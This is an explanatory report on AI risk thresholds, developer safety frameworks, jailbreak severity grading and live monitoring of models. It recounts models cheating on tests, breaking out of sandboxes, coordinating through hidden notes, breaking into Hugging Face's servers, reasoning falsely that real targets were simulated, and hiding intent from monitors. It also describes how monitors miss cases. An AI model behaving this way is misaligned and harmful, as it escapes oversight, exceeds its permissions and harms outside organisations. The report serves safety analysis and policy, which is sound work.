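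SaferAI points out that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers would mostly have to limit what their models can do. They can do much of the preparation before the final training run, predicting the new model's abilities from the trend in earlier models. After training, they still have to measure the indicators and look for dangers that the scenarios don't cover.

### A worked example

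Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to use a model for one kind of large attack. When the model helps, an attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the harm. The acceptable chance of this harm is 1 in 1,000 a year.

Without safeguards, the expected number of harms is 200 × 1/1,000, or one every five years, which is 200 times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance, the safeguards can let through only one attempt a year, so they must stop 99.5%. In general:

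share to stop ≥ 1 − T / (N × q)

T is the tolerance, N is the number of attempts a year, and q is the chance that an attempt made with the model's help causes the harm. The formula is a close approximation when T is small.

If new tests put q at 1 in 100, the safeguards must stop 99.95% of attempts instead of 99.5%. They can then let through only one attempt every ten years, a tenth as many as before.

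In SaferAI's terms, the risk indicator is the model's score on tasks that experts have linked to values of q, and the control indicator is the share of attempts stopped. The developer can also start from its safeguards and calculate the highest q the tolerance allows. If its best safeguards stop 99% of attempts, two get through each year, and q can be at most 1 in 2,000. The model's q was above that limit even before the new tests, so the developer would have to hold the model back or make it less capable.

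### How uncertainty in the inputs spreads

None of these inputs is known precisely. Suppose N could be anywhere from 100 to 400, and q anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300. The safeguards need to stop 97% of attempts if both are at the low end and 99.925% if both are at the high end. The allowed failure rate therefore ranges from 1 attempt in 33 to about 1 in 1,300, a fortyfold difference. Disagreement about T matters just as much, since a tolerance ten times stricter requires a failure rate ten times lower.

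Using the middle estimate understates the risk. If q is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, its average is about 1 in 270, nearly four times the middle value. The safeguards then need to stop about 99.87% of attempts instead of 99.5%. The worst of the three possibilities accounts for most of the risk, so a developer can't ignore it just because it is less likely than not.

The developer also has to measure how well its safeguards work. To show with 95% confidence that they stop at least 99.5% of attacks, it needs to run about 600 test attacks and have the safeguards stop every one. Showing that they stop at least 99.95% takes about 6,000. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks, so 6,000 variations on one known jailbreak would show very little about how well the safeguards stop a new one.

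A shared jailbreak could push the risk over the limit by itself. Suppose the safeguards normally stop every attempt, but there is a 2% chance each year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works on all 200 attempts. An average of four attempts a year (2% of 200) would then succeed, which is more than the one that the tolerance allows. Tests run before the jailbreak was published would have shown the safeguards stopping every attempt.

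Safeguards can also leave some traffic unchecked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. In the worked example, if 1% of the attempts came through such a gap, two a year would succeed in getting past the safeguards, which is already double the limit.

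Anthropic does compare its safeguards with a measurable standard. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic counted the goal as met in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This is useful evidence about the quality of its testing, but it does not show what share of real attempts the classifiers stop.

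The inputs are too uncertain to certify a model as safe using this method. It is still useful because it shows which number would change the decision and requires the developer to write down assumptions that others can dispute.

### What three developers' frameworks say

The leading developers define their thresholds mostly in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High capability, which amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which opens up new ones. Anthropic's framework describes four dangerous situations, which cover two kinds of biological and chemical weapons work, models acting against their operators' wishes, and automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels".

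Two secondary sources help fill in the Google DeepMind column of the table. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, judges the new governance section thin. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, summarises the deployment rule.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
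| Example of a threshold | Critical cyber: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | A level at which the model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards |
| Test | Evaluations and expert judgment | Tests and other evidence, with no decisive test fixed in advance | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment of whether the risk is acceptable |
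| Response | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | The company's own planned safeguards, plus stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry | An internal body must approve a safety case before broad deployment |
| Who may change the framework | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The company, with limited outside accountability |

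OpenAI's cyber threshold is the most concrete of these. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model can also reach the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Testers can try to show either ability directly, but they still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which targets are hardened enough.

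Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one year, and it is plausible that automated research is largely responsible. If a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in computation, a year at the doubled rate equals the gain from an 81-fold increase. Anthropic can measure some of that progress, but it has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

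The frameworks also differ in how firmly they commit the company to act. Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to apply whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the stricter ones on its own. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If several companies reach a threshold within months of each other, this promise is much weaker than SaferAI's rule that development must stop when safeguards fall short.

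All three companies now rely heavily on safety cases or similar arguments, which combine many kinds of evidence to show why a model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a goal the company is working towards, because each new level of AI ability brings complications that make aviation-style rigour difficult. An argument can include evidence that a single score would miss. But two honest reviewers can disagree about the same argument, and a developer can more easily convince itself that a model is safe by writing an argument than after the model has failed a numerical test.

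### Thresholds that developers rewrote

OpenAI cut its levels from four to two in April 2025, dropping Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lower levels helped people judge how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported this in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* as a retreat on mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

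*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique from the time, noted that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities, the highest level in the revised framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment, and to suit future models better.

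OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had therefore applied its existing definition before replacing the framework, which is evidence against the suspicion that it changed the threshold so that the model wouldn't meet it. But OpenAI needed to rewrite the framework when the first model reached its top level, so the framework was not ready for that model.

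Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times as its models approached the threshold. In March 2025 the company split it into a lower threshold for a model that could do the work of a junior researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. By February 2026 Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross even the lower threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

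Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole framework. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Anthropic also argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, considers it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that the company won't follow. That is fair, but the new framework mostly drops the old requirement that Anthropic act on its own.

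The rewritten threshold was also ambiguous. It referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or each researcher's output. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double progress, because they also need computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic made the threshold easier to check by specifying that it meant progress in capabilities.

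METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that surveys on such questions rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and that Anthropic's argument neglects the possibility that AI substantially speeds up research before it can do all of the research itself.

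Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Testing that directly would mean developing a new weapon. According to gentic.news, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model met the threshold for known weapons but not for new ones, and applied protections for both anyway. The article argues that weak measurement makes companies more likely to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels to correct this. Google DeepMind moved towards this in April 2026 by adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

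*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic reached two different conclusions about automated research within two days in November 2026. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

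The difference affects whether Anthropic must get outside review. Its policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. A forecast about future models does not clearly make any existing model highly capable, so Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without the review requirement applying to any of its models.

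## What live risk indicators measure and how far they can be trusted

Developers mostly apply the thresholds in their safety frameworks when they test a model, before or around its release. Live risk indicators update continuously while a model is in training or in use, so they can reveal problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored access.

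### What developers can watch

The most plentiful signal is the number of requests that safety classifiers flag or block, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as testing whether a company's network can be broken into. It expects to allow many low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, and it does not aim to block benign ones, such as fixing known flaws. In practice, it blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones because it leaves a "safety margin" to avoid missing dangerous requests. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the number of blocks would have risen even if users had asked for the same things.

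Security professionals also do much of the high-risk work legitimately. Whether the work is a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier often cannot determine that from the request.

Confirmed jailbreaks are rarer and more informative, because someone has checked that the safeguards failed. Developers find some through their own monitoring, and outsiders report others. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the platform HackerOne. A new reporting scheme can therefore raise the count even if the model hasn't changed.

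Developers can also look for patterns across accounts. One request to scan a hospital's network may come from the hospital's own staff, but fifty new accounts making similar requests about fifty hospitals in a day probably don't belong to hospital staff. OpenAI monitors for malicious cyber activity across its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models' Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*.

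Other indicators track the model's own behaviour. A model working as an agent runs commands, opens files and visits websites, and software can log each step. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. A second language model now commonly reviews the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing each word. A small classifier can learn which patterns tend to accompany, say, an attempted break-in, and it does not rely on what the model writes.

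Ordinary security software can also catch a model misbehaving. In one cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat. Eventually it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, and this set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage and leaked no information. An alert like this doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but it comes only after the model has tried to get in.

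### Following an alert through OpenAI's system

These checks differ greatly in how much computation they need, so developers run the least demanding ones on everything and save the most demanding ones for whatever looks suspicious. The system that OpenAI described in August 2026 starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). This takes relatively little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers that the classifiers use.

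Suppose a model in training starts collecting passwords during a programming task. The classifiers flag this and pass it to automated investigators, which are AI systems that use more computation. OpenAI says the investigators examine the model's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The sequence matters because opening a file of passwords may be part of the task, but opening it and then connecting to an unfamiliar server probably is not. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who must quickly clear the alert or pause the work.

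By the end of October, the automated part had four layers, followed by human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the four as activation probes (the classifiers on internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

OpenAI's 30-minute target for issuing an alert starts when its monitoring detects the activity. If the classifiers miss the first two hours of a break-in, an alert can meet the target and still arrive two and a half hours after the break-in began.

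The system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitors, though OpenAI notes that this varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not pass the cost on to customers, because it comes from internal research. Outsiders cannot work out the total cost because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to the company's total computing if a tenth of it were monitored, and 20% if all of it were, which would be a considerable expense for a company that does not expect to make a profit before 2030.

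Coverage matters at least as much as accuracy, because an indicator that covers only part of a company's work can stay at zero while a model breaks into another company's systems. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models, which it considered riskiest, and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors all use with tools.

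OpenAI checks whether its monitors work by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic and having testers try to beat them. In July it replayed a small set of sessions in which the long-task model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the safeguards after studying those failures, so the replay shows less about how they would handle new kinds of misbehavior.

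### Why most alerts are false

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a developer handles a billion requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces 95 true alerts and about a million false ones, so only about 1 alert in 10,500 is true. In general:

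share of alerts that are true = (D × d) / (D × d + H × f)

D is the number of dangerous requests, d is the share of them that the classifier detects, H is the number of harmless requests, and f is the share of those that it wrongly flags. H is about ten million times as large as D, so even a tiny f produces far more false alerts than true ones. For half the alerts to be true, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 10 million harmless requests.

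A second stage helps a great deal. Suppose an AI reviewer dismisses 99.9% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 1,000 false alerts and 86 true ones remain, so about 8% are true. The reviewer handles a million requests instead of a billion, so it can use a thousand times as much computation per request as the first stage for the same total computation. If staff then take ten minutes to check each remaining alert, the work takes about 180 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts.

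A third stage that dismissed 99% of the remaining false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones would leave about 10 false alerts and 77 true ones. Two people could then handle the workload, but each stage also misses some dangerous requests. Together, the three stages would miss 23 of the 100, compared with 5 for the classifier alone.

These figures are probably optimistic. The harmless requests that reach the reviewer are the ones the classifier flagged as dangerous, so they are harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary requests.

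Anthropic had the same problem when it searched its records for past incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and Anthropic already knew about all four.

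An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents. It left out a set of test runs that also turned out to have had internet access. In August, Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the search did not include those transcripts.

### Why a rate makes a better trigger than an alert

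A developer can investigate a thousand false alerts a day, but a government cannot order a model offline that often. Counting alerts would not help a regulator much either, because a small change in the classifier's false-alarm rate can raise the count more than a doubling of dangerous requests. In the two-stage example, a day without any dangerous requests would still bring about 1,000 alerts. If dangerous requests doubled from 100 to 200, staff would see only 86 more alerts, but if the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, they would see 100 more.

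Confirmed cases are a much better basis for a trigger, but a single one may still be too little to act on. Suppose a developer confirms an average of four severe bypasses in a normal week, where a severe bypass means someone got past the safeguards and obtained seriously dangerous help. A trigger set at one bypass would trip in 98% of normal weeks.

Suppose the regulator sets the trigger at 10 a week instead. If bypasses occur independently, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of 4, the chance of 10 or more is about 0.8%, so the trigger trips by chance about once every 123 weeks, or 2.4 years. If the true rate doubles to 8 a week, the chance rises to 28%, and the trigger trips after about 3.5 weeks on average. A higher trigger gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change:

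| Trigger (severe bypasses in a week) | Average time between false alarms, at 4 a week | Average time to trip after the rate doubles to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 | 2.4 years | 3.5 weeks |
| 12 | 21 years | 9 weeks |

With the trigger at 10, about 28 severe bypasses would occur in those 3.5 weeks, 14 more than normal. The trigger detects larger increases sooner. If the rate jumped to 20 a week, it would almost certainly trip in the first week.

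Real bypasses tend to cluster, because people share methods and try again after they succeed. If bypasses still averaged four a week but always came in pairs, chance would trip a trigger of 10 about every 19 weeks instead of every 2.4 years. False alarms would also be more frequent with more developers. Even without clustering, if ten developers each had this trigger and this average, chance would trip one of the ten triggers about every three months. A regulator would need to measure how much the count normally varies before choosing a trigger.

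It would also have to choose between the number of bypasses and the rate per million requests. If a product's users double and its safeguards stay the same, the number of bypasses doubles but the rate does not change. The number is a risk indicator, since harm depends on how many people get dangerous help, and the rate is a control indicator. A developer that reports only the rate could appear to be doing well while its product causes more harm as usage grows.

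### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Any such trigger depends on what counts as "severe". In early July 2026, after a dispute over the seriousness of one jailbreak had led to the June order, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been developing with industry partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

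- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth: how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on only a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
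- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. If it is already public, it gets the full score. If it takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person has reported it in confidence, it scores 0.

The axes separate knowledge of hacking, which capability gain concerns, from skill with AI models, which ease of weaponization concerns. For example, a jailbreak might give a skilled hacker valuable help but be very difficult to use. Capability gain is lower if the model produces a mix of working and useless results, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.

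The four scores add up to a provisional level, except that a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

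This discretion makes up for a weakness in adding scores. A jailbreak that produces one devastating attack, and that only its finder knows about, could score 4 for capability gain and 0 for both breadth and discoverability, so its total would be too low for the danger it poses.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is at level 4, and a database attack that appears in common tutorials is at level 0.

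Anthropic also uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how the same output can get different scores at different times. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have scored well above zero. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak today would give attackers nothing new and be at level 0.

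A moving baseline makes sense for a decision about one model, since taking the model offline achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it is misleading as a measure of total danger. Suppose a regulator counts jailbreaks at level 3 or above, and a rival company releases a model that finds the same flaws without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks of the first model then drop below level 3, so the count falls even though attackers have more help than before. Limits on marginal risk have the same problem when competitors' models serve as the baseline.

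A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores 0 for discoverability, even though a criminal may already have found it. If someone later publishes it, the score jumps to the maximum, so a regulator would need to have old jailbreaks scored again.

The scale still gives developers and governments more precise terms than "narrow" and "universal". An official who disagrees with a company about a jailbreak could at least use it to find out whether they disagree about the jailbreak's breadth or about what existing tools can do. But the scale covers only cyberattacks, so a regulator would need other scales for biological weapons and for models that act outside anyone's control.

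### Cases that no monitor catches

A count of detected cases is a minimum. AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests and adjusted it several times to reduce false alarms. AISI then ran the monitor on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. The estimate of missed cases is also incomplete, because staff can only collect examples of cheating that they recognise.

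Running two different monitors can give a rough estimate of the total number of cases. Suppose one monitor finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second monitor found 24 of the first one's 40 cases, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all cases, the total is about 50, because 30 is 60% of 50. That is four more than the 46 cases the two monitors found. But if both monitors tend to miss the same cases, the true total is higher.

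Some dangers give no early signal. A person planning a biological attack might ask a model a few questions, close the account and spend a year in a laboratory. If the classifiers miss those questions, the next signal could be the attack itself. Developers also cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers. Rates work best for harms that are frequent enough to count, such as attempted break-ins, and worst for a catastrophe that happens once.

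### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In pre-release tests of models, AISI found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening. Taylor and colleagues report that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

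Written reasoning is a particular concern because it can mislead monitors. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to use software tampering to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that took the written reasoning at face value could have dismissed the attack as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

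Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so a monitor that does well in staged tests may do worse in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. That was up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

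### Indicators that become targets

Training can make an indicator useless. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan. Suspicious reasoning becomes rarer in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the indicator which has happened. According to The Next Web, earlier OpenAI research found that monitoring reasoning does not stop all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. As a precaution, developers can keep some monitors out of training so that the model does not learn to satisfy them.

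People also respond to targets. If a government steps in at 10 severe bypasses a week, a developer with 9 has a reason to classify the next one as moderate, or to assign fewer staff to read conversations. The CJS scale partly guards against this, since assessors cannot lower the provisional level. But someone still has to judge how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, and a company can do so in its own favor.

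A regulator could make manipulation harder by asking how many conversations staff read as well as how many bypasses they confirmed. It could also have an independent evaluator slip known test cases into the traffic and record how many the developer catches. If a developer's catch rate fell from 90% to 45% while its confirmed bypasses stayed at four a week, the true number of bypasses would have roughly doubled.

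### Privacy and stored conversations

Monitoring on this scale also requires people to read many innocent users' conversations. In the two-stage example, reviewers would find 86 dangerous requests a day but also read about 1,000 harmless ones, or 365,000 a year. Many of the harmless requests would come from security staff, researchers and novelists, whose legitimate work is most likely to look suspicious. Adding automated stages reduces the number that people read but misses more real cases. One advantage of a rate, such as four severe bypasses a week, is that a developer can report it to a regulator without handing over anybody's conversations.

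A developer can review only the conversations it has kept. Anthropic's 30-day limit for customer data is probably long enough to follow up an alert from last week, but not to reconstruct a slow campaign or to check old traffic for a jailbreak discovered later. Longer storage would help with both, but it would also expose more private material to hackers, curious employees and court orders. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it had kept the records of its own tests. If the same thing had happened in a customer's account, Anthropic would have deleted the evidence under a 30-day limit about six months before anyone looked.

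## What developers do when an indicator crosses a line

A developer whose staff confirm a dangerous rise in an indicator can do anything from refusing one request to halting a training run. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out many of the options in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which drew on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use a model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The paper advised developers to keep control of access to their models, prepare these responses before an emergency and get customers to accept them in advance.

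### The range of responses

The table runs from the mildest response to the strongest. The speeds are rough and apply only to models that the developer hosts.

| Response | Speed | Cost, and who bears it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | Under a second | The user gets no answer | Yes |
| Send the request to a weaker model | Under a second | The user gets a worse answer | Yes |
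| Suspend an account | Minutes, once staff have reviewed it | The customer loses access, and the developer a customer | Yes |
| Tighten a classifier | Hours to adjust, weeks to retrain | Legitimate users, such as security staff, get more refusals | Yes |
| Limit a feature, such as running code | Minutes to hours | Customers' products that rely on the feature stop working | Yes, though some customers will have left |
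| Restrict access to vetted users | Hours to close access, weeks to vet people | Everyone else loses the model, and the developer loses sales | Yes |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours, if the old version is ready to run | Users lose the improvements | Yes |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | All users lose the model, and the developer loses its revenue | Yes, though some customers will have left |
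| Pause training | Seconds to hours | The developer pays for idle chips and falls behind | Training can resume from a saved copy, but the delay is permanent |

Mild responses, such as tightening classifiers, mostly burden users. The developer bears much more of the burden of strong responses, so it has a financial reason to keep tightening classifiers when it ought to withdraw the model.

Reversing a response is also much easier than reversing the harm. A developer can restore a suspended account in minutes, but suspending it does not take back an attack program the model has already written. This favours acting early on weak evidence when the response is easy to undo. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because the update made the model flatter its users.

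The right response also depends on where the danger comes from. Most of the options in the table protect against customers who misuse a released model. They would not have helped with OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026, which happened while the models were working on the company's own tests and no customer was involved.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The break-in began in July 2026, when AI models tried to cheat on an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some of them looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and identified Hugging Face as a possible source.

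OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier occasions when staff could have intervened. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, and around the same time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

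A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, so they took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents in separate tests were working together.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. METR (2026), which investigated with the non-profit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

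Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, four days after the announcement, when a new alert led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI then acted quickly, blocking the test and cutting its research models' network access on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and had locked away the weights. The shutdown missed another version from the same family, which staff found still in use and shut down on 29 July.

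OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But an alert had already reached staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. Better detection would not have changed that decision. To address this, OpenAI's plan also defines which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or end the work.

Outsiders could check much more about this incident than about most. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood data on the agents' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Hugging Face also had its own records of the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

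### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so its framework also required it to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

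Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, a different model from the same family had regained administrator control of OpenAI's software server on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left there.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, with safety research taking priority.

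OpenAI did not say in its announcement who decided on the pause. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its leaders can approve or reject the safeguards that its internal safety group recommends. Outsiders could compare the announcement with the framework, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of which training runs had stopped and for how long.

The announcement also introduced the rule that staff must pause flagged work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a half-hour halt costs $100,000 and a two-week halt costs about $67 million, less the value of any other work the chips can do. If only 1 alarm in 100 were true, halting for half an hour at every alarm would cost $10 million per true alarm. That is a reasonable price for catching another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but too much for catching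 a minor breach of the rules.

The rule still relied on staff responding when paged and on an order to halt the test working. OpenAI was developing a way to end tests automatically if staff did not respond.

### The September escape and the second pause

On 20 September, another research model got around its restrictions during training. It was working on a search task that should have used only an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filter on domain name lookups, which computers use to find one another on the internet, and contacted a public chatbot.

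According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and about two and a half more hours passed before anyone halted the run by hand.

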